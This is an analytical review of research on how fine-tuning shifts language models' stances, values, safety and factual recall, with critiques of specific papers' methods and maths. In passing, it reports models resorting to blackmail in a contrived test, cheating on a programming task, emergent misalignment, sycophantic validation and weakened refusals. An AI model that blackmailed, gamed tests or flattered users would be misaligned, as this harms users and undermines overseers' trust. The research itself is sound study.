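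Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and moves it only partway towards the others. That fits Qwen-3-4B, which moved further towards support than towards opposition on nine of the eleven topics, but not Llama-3-3B, which moved further towards opposition on six. Part of the difference may come from where each model started, since a model that already supports something most of the time can't support it much more.

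Their explanation is also doubtful. They say DPO's training signal is strongest when the reference policy already gives the preferred answer a high probability. But at the start of training, the model and the reference policy are identical, so both log-ratios in the DPO loss are zero and the loss gives every pair the same weight, whatever its stance.

The researchers trained each of the three algorithms with the settings that earlier work recommended, so DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 20 times as high as the rate for PPO and SimPO. DPO's larger drift might therefore be due mostly to its learning rate rather than its loss function. Running all three algorithms at several learning rates would test this. The researchers attribute SimPO's small drift to its target margin, the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's, after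 which the training signal fades. Yet when they varied the margin, the drift hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the cause is structural, but if the margin were limiting the drift, a larger margin should have allowed more of it.

PPO's apparently small effect on values may not hold in general either. In models that had been through SFT on Alpaca, PPO training towards the opposing answers raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54. Both shifts are larger than DPO's on the same topics. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B for these results, which is surely a copying error, so we can't tell which model the numbers describe. If they are right for either one, PPO does not reliably preserve values.

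The difference may arise because PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself. A model that learned from WildChat to stay neutral will rarely write a partisan answer, so the reward model has few to reward. DPO doesn't have this limitation because the partisan answers are in its training data.

Bhatia and colleagues also varied $\beta$, the coefficient that ties a model to its reference policy. Under PPO, a larger $\beta$ led to less drift. For DPO, they write that a smaller $\beta$ holds the model closer to the reference, but the loss implies the reverse. The DPO loss multiplies $\beta$ by the gap between the two log-ratios, and the training signal fades as this product grows. For the product to reach 2, the gap has to be 20 if $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 4 if $\beta$ is 0.5, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further before the signal fades. A developer who wants to limit drift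 under DPO should start by raising $\beta$ and then measure the result.

### The same comparison in Gemini

All of these models are small, and the datasets are public, so a commercial developer might not use them. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal research update, reports a similar comparison for two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The company's interpretability researchers gave the pre-trained versions only Gemini's usual SFT and compared them with the production versions, which had also been through later training stages such as reinforcement learning.

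The SFT-only and production models scored about the same on tests covering dilemmas about whether to behave well, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task that involved speeding up an algorithm. The researchers also ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts through the models and had automated raters look for various behaviours. The result surprised the researchers, who limit it to Gemini and say future versions may differ.

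This is good evidence that the stages after SFT add little to a model's dispositions. It doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pre-training, because all the models compared had been through both. It also concerns only safety, and a model could become more deferential to authority without giving more unsafe answers.

### Mathematics, medicine and law

A company that fine-tunes a medical chatbot usually starts with a model that has already been through SFT, and uses data with no opinions on immigration. The opening experiment in *VISA* is closer to this case. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models of different sizes on data about mathematics, medicine and law, which they call "seemingly neutral", and scored the models on the paper's four value dimensions before and after. They report that the models' values shifted sharply.

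The paper presents the shift as a chart, and its size and consistency across subjects are hard to judge. A later experiment in the same paper gives drift scores of 0.12 and 0.08 for two Qwen3 models fine-tuned on mathematics, but the paper doesn't explain the scale. A change of style is also hard to rule out. Fine-tuning on worked solutions may well make a model's answers shorter and more methodical, and GPT-4o, which must choose one answer in every comparison, could mistake a methodical answer for a more "secular-rational" one. Fine-tuning the same models on the same solutions rewritten in a chattier style would help test this. If the drift changed a lot, much of it would be due to style.

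Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to latent biases in the training data. This is plausible for medicine and law. A medical answer that tells patients to follow instructions expresses conformity, and a model can learn that value along with the pharmacology. The bias is much harder to identify in mathematics, because proofs contain nothing about topics such as gender roles.

### Traits inherited from another model

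Much fine-tuning data now comes from other models, and a model trained to imitate another's answers can also pick up its habits. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat makes models neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers, often refused to take sides. On this account, the users who asked the questions had little influence. The researchers also cite earlier findings that synthetic instruction data like Alpaca tends to be overly agreeable, which would explain the 67% support.

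In these cases the habit is visible in the data, so an obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up by the team that studied Gemini, reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers examined three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone and that other models lack: expressing negative emotion, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They discuss seven hypotheses for why filtering fails.

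A filter might miss some examples of a trait, or the remaining examples might contain weaker signs of it. A stranger possibility is subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from outputs that have no visible connection with it, such as lists of numbers. If subliminal learning accounts for some drift, reading the data won't reveal the danger, and a company would do better to check the values of the model that wrote the data. It could even explain drift after training on mathematics, if a model wrote the solutions. The results in *Value Drifts* don't require this explanation, because the stances that GPT-4o found in the data already match the models' own.

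### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task sometimes makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The paper usually cited for it is by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, where the narrow task was writing code.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, tested how much fine-tuning on several kinds of data changes a model's values. They fine-tuned two small models, in most cases on only 100 examples. Each model was trained both by adjusting all its parameters and by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. After training, they gave the models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful).

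| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| Alpaca, random examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| School mathematics | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| Alpaca, selected examples | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
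| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

Under LoRA, bad financial advice made Llama almost as harmful as explicitly harmful data did, an example of narrow training having a broad effect, since the advice has no obvious connection to AdvBench's requests. But a company is unlikely to train on bad advice on purpose, so the rows for harmless data matter more for ordinary fine-tuning. The two models differ greatly in those rows. Training on a hundred school mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to around 3.5, close to the effect of bad medical advice, but barely affected Llama.

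Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. This is true of all 14 scores for Qwen but only 12 of the 14 for Llama. After LoRA fine-tuning on either dialogue summaries or mathematics, Llama scored 1.10, no worse than before.

The table has one score per combination and no margins of error, and both models are tiny by current standards, so little can be concluded from the exact order of the rows.

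One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model learns a character as well as a task. Someone who gives reckless financial advice is probably careless about other people in general, and a model trained to write like that person may become careless in the same way. Springer and colleagues cite work that traced the effect to "persona shifts" in a model's internal representations. The explanation fits training on bad advice better than training on mathematics, because someone who solves school problems correctly has no particular reason to help with a crime.

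Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to predict the next token. Using simple tools, they could work out from those biases what the training had been about. This makes it less surprising that training on one subject can affect answers about another, but it doesn't show that the model's values changed.

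### The geometric account

Springer and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of how harmless training can damage safety. They treat alignment as a set of skills, such as refusing dangerous requests. Each skill has a distribution $D$ of prompts $x$ and ideal answers $y$, and the model's utility for that skill is the average log-probability it gives to those answers:

$$u(\theta) = E_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

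The damage is $\Delta u = u(\theta^*) - u(\theta)$, where $\theta^*$ is the parameters before fine-tuning. They assume the original model matches the ideal answers exactly, so the damage equals the KL divergence between the old model and the new one, averaged over the prompts that test the skill. No real model is perfectly aligned, but they show that a weaker assumption about the model's immediate neighborhood is enough.

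For a small change in the parameters, $\Delta\theta$, the damage is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's answers respond to a small step in each direction. The argument needs three conditions. First, $F$ must be large in only a few directions, so that the skill is fragile there and robust everywhere else. Second, the fine-tuning updates must start out almost perpendicular to those fragile directions.

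If a model has 3 billion parameters and 1,000 fragile directions, a random update would put only about one three-millionth of its squared length into them, which makes fine-tuning seem safe. Some proposed defences rely on this idea and block any part of an update that points in a fragile direction.

The third condition, curvature coupling, causes the trouble. Suppose a model has just two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and safety depends only on $b$. The loss for a mathematics task is $-a - cab$, where $c$ is a positive constant. At the start, when both parameters are zero, only a change in $a$ reduces the loss, so training doesn't change $b$. Once $a$ has grown, raising $b$ also reduces the loss. After a short training time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $ct^2/2$. Training has therefore moved the model in the fragile direction, $b$, even though it began at a right angle to it.

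The damage depends on the square of $b$, so in this example it grows as $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues claim the same fourth-power growth for real models that meet the three conditions. This would explain why safety can seem stable for a while and then fail suddenly.

Their proof doesn't quite establish this. In the example, the damage depends only on $b$. In the general case, their lower bound on the damage also subtracts an error term that can grow as $t^3$, because the approximation above becomes less accurate as the parameters move. For small $t$, a cube is much larger than a fourth power. With $t = 0.1$ and all constants equal to 1, the bound is about 0.00001 minus 0.001, which is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any damage. The law may still hold for some models over some stretch of training, but the proof doesn't show that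 it holds early on, where they claim it does.

They also call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but this applies only where the three conditions hold. They tested the first condition by estimating $F$ from 100 safe answers, and found a few large values followed by a steep drop. If they used one gradient per answer, some of that drop was guaranteed, since a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with any sensitivity. They didn't measure curvature coupling because it would have required too much compute.

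They did measure an "overlap score", which puts the actual change in the parameters into the formula for damage. After full fine-tuning, the bad advice and the openly harmful data had high scores and the harmless data had low ones, which is encouraging. However, the selected Alpaca examples scored close to harmless data despite the harm they did, and under LoRA the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. A high score also shows only that the parameters ended up in a fragile region. They could have headed there from the first step, without any effect of curvature. Testing whether curvature played a role would require recording the overlap throughout training to see whether it starts near zero and then accelerates.

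The theory could cover values as well as safety if leaving decisions to the patient were treated as one of the skills. A developer would then need to find the directions in which that habit is fragile, but Springer and colleagues looked only for directions that affect safety.

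## What happens to other values when one is trained on purpose?

Training a model towards one value can change its other behaviour in unintended ways. Llama-2 models trained on people's value profiles wrote more toxic text, and models steered towards creativity refused fewer harmful requests. There is weaker evidence that a model's values are linked, so that changing one changes others. Chen and Shen claim this in *Value Alignment Tax*, but the results on their main measure are hard to distinguish from chance.

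### Gain, deviation and coupling

Chen and Shen start from their ratings of actions in everyday scenes. For each scene $s$ and each of Schwartz's ten values $v$, they subtract the model's score before an intervention from its score afterwards, which gives a shift $\delta_s(v)$. The gain is the average shift of the value they were trying to change. To measure the effect on another value $w$, they divide its average shift by the size of the gain:

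$$\tilde{\delta}_v(w) = \frac{E_s[\delta_s(w)]}{|\text{Gain}(v)|}$$

They call this the gain-normalised deviation. If it is 0.5, the other value moved half as far as the target did.

Two values can have the same average shift without moving in the same scenes, so Chen and Shen also measure coupling. They rank the scenes by how far each value shifted and compare the rankings for each pair of values. The result, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations for all pairs form a matrix $R$. The tax on a single value, VAT, is the square root of the sum of the squares in its row. The tax on the whole system is

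$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R\rVert_F}{\sqrt{|V|}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of every squared entry in the matrix and $|V|$ is the number of values.

Suppose someone trains a model towards security and measures three values in five scenes. These shifts are invented.

| Value | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Scene 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
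| Security | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Conformity | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stimulation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The gain is 0.3. The gain-normalised deviation is 0.33 for conformity and 0 for stimulation. The rank correlations are 0.9 between security and conformity, −0.8 between security and stimulation, and −0.6 between conformity and stimulation. Each correlation appears twice in the matrix, and the diagonal has three ones because every value correlates perfectly with itself. The squares of the nine entries add up to 6.62, so nVAT is $\sqrt{6.62}/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.49.

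Stimulation adds a lot to this total even though its average didn't change, because it fell in the scenes where security rose most. But nVAT can miss a change that an average would show. If training had raised conformity by exactly 0.2 in every scene, nVAT would not detect the rise, because there would be no ranking of scenes to correlate.

The two measures should therefore be read together. Chen and Shen define the gain-normalised deviation, but none of their tables or charts reports it, so readers can't tell how far the other values moved on average. A hospital that wanted a more safety-conscious chatbot would probably ask for that number first.

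### Steering four models

Chen and Shen divided their 29,568 items by scene and kept 9,002 for testing. They steered four models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by putting two, four or eight example decisions before each question. The examples either all favoured the target value or all opposed it. The main experiments strengthened security and weakened power, stimulation and hedonism. The reported gains appear to count movement in the intended direction, so a successful reduction in hedonism has a positive gain.

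The gains varied widely. Eight examples shifted Gemini by 0.83 on hedonism, while four examples moved GPT-4o-mini 0.18 in the wrong direction on stimulation. In these experiments, nVAT stayed between 0.09 and 0.15.

Chen and Shen emphasise that similar gains can come with different taxes. For example, DeepSeek shifted by 0.11 on power with an nVAT of 0.09, and GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.12 with an nVAT of 0.14. But this comparison is between models. Within each model, nVAT varied little, from 0.09 to 0.12 for DeepSeek and from 0.12 to 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini, whatever the target and the number of examples. It would therefore be of little help to a developer choosing between two ways of steering the same model.

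Chen and Shen also found that conformity, tradition and security often had the highest VAT, whichever value they steered. These three values are adjacent on Schwartz's circle, and Chen and Shen conclude that the trade-offs in models follow the structure of human values.

Some of Chen and Shen's examples show what a side effect might look like. In one, volunteers are helping at a crowded health fair. Before steering, the model guides families to the services and offers to watch their children. After steering against power, it avoids directing anyone and waits quietly while the families manage on their own, so it is less bossy but also less helpful. Chen and Shen picked these examples because the change was large, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

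### Is the tax larger than chance?

The printed formula for nVAT can't produce the reported figures. With ten values, the 1s on the matrix's diagonal add 10 to the sum of squares, so nVAT must be at least $\sqrt{10}/\sqrt{10} = 1$, even if the values are unrelated. Chen and Shen's published conference version has the same formula, but they presumably left out the diagonal when calculating nVAT, as they did in their charts of the matrix. In that case, the typical correlation (the root mean square) is a third of nVAT, so an nVAT of 0.11 means a tiny typical correlation of about 0.04.

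Correlations of 0.04 are even smaller than chance should produce. Only a whole scene has ratings for all ten values, and the test set contains about 80 scenes. With that many, the correlation between two unrelated values will typically be about 0.11 above or below zero. Correlations as small as 0.04 would need several hundred independent scenes, so the calculation probably differs from the formula in some other way too. The code linked in Chen and Shen's paper should show whether it does.

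Chen and Shen describe nVAT in words as the "average magnitude" of the coupling between values. If that is what they calculated, unrelated values would score between 0.09 and 0.11 by chance, depending on the type of average. DeepSeek and Qwen score about that, and Gemini slightly more. GPT-4o-mini scores high enough that it may reflect some real coupling. If Chen and Shen counted the actions that express a value and those that suppress it as separate samples, there would be about 160 samples, and the chance level would fall to between 0.06 and 0.08. The reported scores would then be above chance, but still small.

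The Gini coefficient gives the same impression and doesn't depend on how Chen and Shen scaled nVAT. It is 0 when every value has the same VAT, and they use it to show that some values account for more of the tax than others. It averages 0.12 over the 48 results in the main prompting table, but by a rough calculation, ten unrelated values would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.11 through chance alone.

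The tax also barely depends on whether the steering worked. nVAT was 0.12 early in one DPO run on Qwen, when the gain was −0.005, and 0.13 when Gemini's hedonism shifted by 0.83. One would expect the tax to be lower when the steering has achieved nothing.

Chen and Shen checked that their results were stable by recalculating nVAT on random selections of 80% of the scenes, and it varied by only 0.01 or 0.02. But a chance correlation in the full set will mostly survive in any 80% of it. The recurrence of conformity, tradition and security is better evidence. However, each comparison for a given model presumably subtracts the same "before" ratings, so any accidental pattern in those ratings would recur whichever value was the target.

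Two easy controls would help. One is to shuffle the scenes separately for each value and recalculate nVAT, which would give the chance level directly. The other is to rate an unmodified model twice and treat the second set of ratings as "after". Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers can change when someone repeats a question, so this second control would show how much tax appears without any change to the model.

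### Does SFT or DPO cost more?

Chen and Shen trained Qwen with both SFT and DPO. They write that SFT achieved higher gains with modest increases in nVAT, while DPO reached similar or higher gains with larger increases in nVAT. Their detailed results for training against power don't support the claim about SFT's gains. The best of six SFT checkpoints gained 0.029, and four moved in the wrong direction. DPO's best checkpoint gained 0.125.

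The averages for all four targets are mixed.

| Target | DPO gain | DPO nVAT | SFT gain | SFT nVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.091 | 0.121 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Power | 0.093 | 0.135 | −0.011 | 0.118 |
| Security | −0.148 | 0.121 | −0.118 | 0.101 |
| Stimulation | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.253 | 0.110 |

SFT was clearly better only for stimulation, where nVAT was practically the same for both methods. Both methods lowered security when they were supposed to raise it. The SFT figure for hedonism comes from a single checkpoint.

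Chen and Shen also looked for the checkpoints with the best trade-offs, those for which no other checkpoint from the same method had both a higher gain and a lower nVAT. One of the two they chose for SFT qualified because it had the lowest nVAT, although its gain was −0.013, meaning the training had failed. A developer using this criterion would need to set a minimum gain first.

### Fifteen values from preference data

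*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) examined side effects in what models write. The researchers avoided Schwartz's list, partly because its questionnaires rely on the respondent having coherent preferences about the world. Their fifteen values are traits that readers could recognise in a text, such as empathy, honesty, creativity and humour, plus two undesirable ones, deception and violence.

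The researchers built a training set for each value from four existing collections of preference pairs, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used a Mistral model to list the values in each answer and kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. They made that answer the preferred one, even if the original raters had rejected it. The sets ranged from 66,509 pairs for empathy to 637 for violence.

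For most values, this reversed the raters' choice in about half the pairs, so training shouldn't have pushed the models consistently towards generally better or worse answers. The undesirable values are an exception, because raters had rejected the answers expressing violence or deception in more than 60% of pairs. Training on those sets may therefore have taught the models other faults of rejected answers.

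The labels are also more accurate for some values than for others. Three people checked each of 100 examples per value, and Arora and colleagues counted a label as correct if any of the three saw the value in the answer. Accuracy averaged 77% but was only 38% for empathy. The researchers suggest that people expect a chatbot to be empathetic, so they notice empathy only when it is unusually strong.

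Arora and colleagues then used DPO to train eight models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families. Some had only been pre-trained, and others already followed instructions. The researchers collected 6,360 answers from each trained model on political topics, such as cryptocurrency regulation, to see which values it expressed.

Training alone had little effect on the models that already followed instructions. The instruction-tuned Mistral expressed the target value in 2.8% of answers before training and 4.5% afterwards. With a system prompt asking for the value and no training, it did so in 42.9% of answers, and with both, in 48.8%. Arora and colleagues mostly report side effects for the combination, which they compare with a model that had neither. For instruction-tuned models, the prompt could therefore account for much of what they found. Comparing the combination with the prompt alone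 would show what training added.

With the prompt in place, models trained for honesty with DPO expressed that value in 59% of answers when $\beta$ was 0.01 and in 16% when it was 0.9. Most of the other values were also expressed less often at higher $\beta$, as expected from the DPO loss.

### Related values, refusals and flattery

Models steered towards one value often expressed related ones. Creativity came with innovation, justice with fairness, and honesty with respect and transparency. When Arora and colleagues tried to induce deception in models that already followed instructions, the most common values in the answers were transparency and accountability. They think the models' earlier safety training overrode the attempt.

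These findings come from lists of the five values each model expressed most often, which don't show what changed. For the models that already followed instructions, respect is in the top five for 12 of the 15 targets, including violence. These models probably express respect all the time. Creativity and innovation are nearly synonymous.

Arora and colleagues also tested safety by giving the models harmful requests from AdvBench and having OpenAI's o4-mini judge whether they complied. Models trained for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often, and those trained for violence or deception refused less often. Refusals fell most in models trained for creativity, which most developers would consider harmless. Perhaps a model trained for creativity treats a harmful request as a writing exercise, although the experiment doesn't test this.

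Checking only the target value could miss this kind of damage. Models steered towards violence refused fewer harmful requests, even though they expressed violence in only about 3% of their answers on political topics, a rate that looks like a failed intervention.

Arora and colleagues also tested the models for fourteen kinds of human-like behaviour, again with o4-mini as the judge. For every target value, the steered models showed more empathy and more validation (affirming the user's opinions and feelings as legitimate). Models steered towards humour sometimes claimed to have a body. According to the abstract, steering towards any of the values increased human-like language but made the models express fewer desires of their own.

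In the abstract, the researchers also call the models more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear), but they infer this from the validation scores. Telling the father that it's natural to worry about his knee and telling him that he is right to take ibuprofen with warfarin would both count as validation. Only the second is sycophantic in a way that could hurt him. To measure this kind of sycophancy, the researchers could have had users state false beliefs and counted how often the models agreed.

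The steered models scored about the same as before on school mathematics and general knowledge. TruthfulQA scores rose for some models and fell for others. As in *Value Drifts*, testing only for lost ability would have revealed very little change.

### Training on people's value profiles

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a separate Llama-2 7B model on each of 154 value profiles. Each profile rates the importance of every one of Schwartz's values from 1 to 6. Fourteen profiles were artificial extremes, which gave a 6 to one value or one group of neighbouring values and a 1 to all the others. The other 140 came from the European Social Survey respondents whose profiles were closest to those extremes.

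Each model first learned to write arguments that fitted its value profile on social issues, and then to predict how much it would agree with statements about values. For comparison, Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on ordinary datasets and, separately, put the value profile in the prompt without any fine-tuning.

The table gives the probability of toxic text when the models continued toxic prompts, and the share of continuations that were negative about people from disfavoured groups.

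| Version of Llama-2 7B | Toxicity probability | Negative about groups |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Alpaca | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Dolly (another instruction set) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Trained on value profiles | 30.9% | 18.5% |

Training on value profiles nearly doubled the probability of toxic text. The arguments in the training data don't obviously explain the increase, since an automated classifier flagged only five of more than 8,000 samples as potentially toxic. Every kind of fine-tuning made the model more negative about groups, but training on value profiles did so less than training on dialogue summaries.

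The averages don't show that the values caused the toxicity. All 154 models learned to argue about social issues, which could produce harsher text whatever the profile. Putting the profile in the prompt hardly affected toxicity, which is some evidence for this. But the prompted models also matched their profiles less closely, so they may have expressed the values more weakly. A good control would be a model trained on the same arguments with all ten values rated equally. The profiles are also lopsided by design, so a chatbot trained on a typical person's values might produce less toxic text.

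Comparing the 154 models avoids the first problem, because they all had the same kind of training. Choi and colleagues gave them harmful requests sorted by type, 330 from one collection and 700 from another, and found significant correlations between particular values and particular risks. They relate these to research on people, such as a 2018 study in which Seddig and Davidov associated interpersonal violence with valuing power and stimulation. They also found that telling a model to disregard the values associated with a risk made it safer, even when the prompt didn't mention safety. This also worked for the original Llama-2. These results make it likely that the values themselves contribute to the harm, in addition to any effect of the training method.

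This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding that positive values increased refusals, because the two studies trained different values and measured different behavior. Choi and colleagues' profiles include people who care mainly about power or pleasure, and in their toxicity test a model continues a sentence rather than deciding whether to refuse a request. Both studies suggest that value training is too broad a category to call safe or unsafe in general.

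### When is a change in another value a cost?

Schwartz's theory suggests that some of the coordination that Chen and Shen count as tax is unavoidable. The same behaviour often serves both security and conformity. "Don't take ibuprofen without asking your doctor" expresses concern for safety and respect for authority, so a model that writes more such sentences will score higher on both values. It is also hard for a model to become more cautious without showing less interest in excitement.

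nVAT doesn't distinguish these expected links from strange ones. It squares the correlations, so security falling as stimulation rises counts the same as the two rising together, which would be much odder. A better measure would compare each correlation with the one that Schwartz's circle predicts and count only the difference. The prediction would need some care, because Schwartz's evidence is about which values the same people hold, while Chen and Shen's correlations are about how one model's ratings shift from scene to scene.

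Links between values can also be useful. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) points out that it is impractical to steer a model separately on each of the many values people care about. If a developer wanted to raise both benevolence and universalism, and knew that raising the first also raised the second, the link would save work. Chen and Shen would still count the rise in universalism as lost precision, which is reasonable if the developer didn't know about the link.

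A change in values can be bad even when theory predicts it. Suppose a hospital trains its chatbot towards security because it wants fewer patients to suffer bleeds. Conformity rises too, as Schwartz's circle of values predicts, and a patient with a bad knee now gets an order where he used to get a choice. The hospital can use the theory to work out which side effects to look for, but it still has to decide which ones it would mind. To do that, it needs the direction and average size of the change in each value. The gain-normalised deviation would provide both, but nVAT doesn't.

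## Why can fine-tuning make a model state more falsehoods?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at recalling facts it used to get right, and it can teach the model to guess when it should say it doesn't know. Both effects are strongest when the training answers contain facts new to the model. In the invented case of the father's knee, the company's exam questions might have covered a new drug that weakens warfarin, and the model might then have started saying that ibuprofen does too. "Hallucinations" here means false statements about the world, not additions to a source text.

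### Learning facts the model didn't know

In a controlled experiment, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pre-trained, to answer short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" from memory (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024).

They first worked out which answers the model already knew. They asked it each question using ten prompts, each with a different set of four example questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question.

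| Category | Which of the model's answers were correct | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer, with all ten sets | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The most probable answer, with some of the sets | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some of the sampled answers | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. They stopped training either when the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, or after 50 passes, when the model could reproduce every training answer. The test questions covered facts that were not in the training sets.

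The model learned the Known examples faster than the Unknown ones, so when accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but they lowered accuracy later in training. A model trained only on Unknown examples scored 37.5% on the test at its peak and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on the HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained only on HighlyKnown examples lost just half a point overall.

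A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of Known examples the model has learned, and $u$ is the share made up of Unknown examples it has learned. If half the training set is Unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

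Stopping early avoids most of the harm, but it doesn't help a company that wants the model to learn the new facts, because the model hasn't learned them by then. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then declined about 40% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right, however long they trained it. At the early stopping point, this replacement cut correct answers from 43% to 36% of all questions and wrong ones from 57% to 22%, a result that a hospital would probably prefer.

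### Forgetting and similar names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat these errors as forgetting. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on the test facts reached 93% in the first pass or two, as the model learned the question-and-answer format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 or 12 points lower with the Unknown facts than without them. The small model's accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown facts, which it knew less securely, dropping from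 about 64% to 43%.

There are at least three possible causes. The model might have limited room for facts, so new ones push out old ones. It might have learned a general habit of answering questions without having the relevant information. Or each new fact might interfere with old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

To tell these explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in every run. Learning a million blended names lowered its score on real places by 39 points, while learning codes never lowered it by more than 4. If lack of room were the problem, a million codes should have lowered the score much more.

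The researchers also made names that were partly blended and partly code. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal representations of each kind of name with its representations of real cities, using a similarity scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
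|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Blend with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Blend with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Blend of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rose steadily with similarity, although the number of facts and the training were the same each time.

### A model of the interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of how a network might store facts. Each subject $x$ (such as Milan) has a key, a vector $k_x$ that represents it inside the network. Each answer $y$ (such as Italy) has an output vector $u_y$. The memory adds up the products of these vectors for all the stored facts, and gives each possible answer a score:

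$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The network returns whichever answer has the highest score.

A training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the memory by $\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives the answers. The step changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

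$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \times \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The first factor is how strongly the step pushes towards $y$, and the second is how much the keys of the two subjects overlap.

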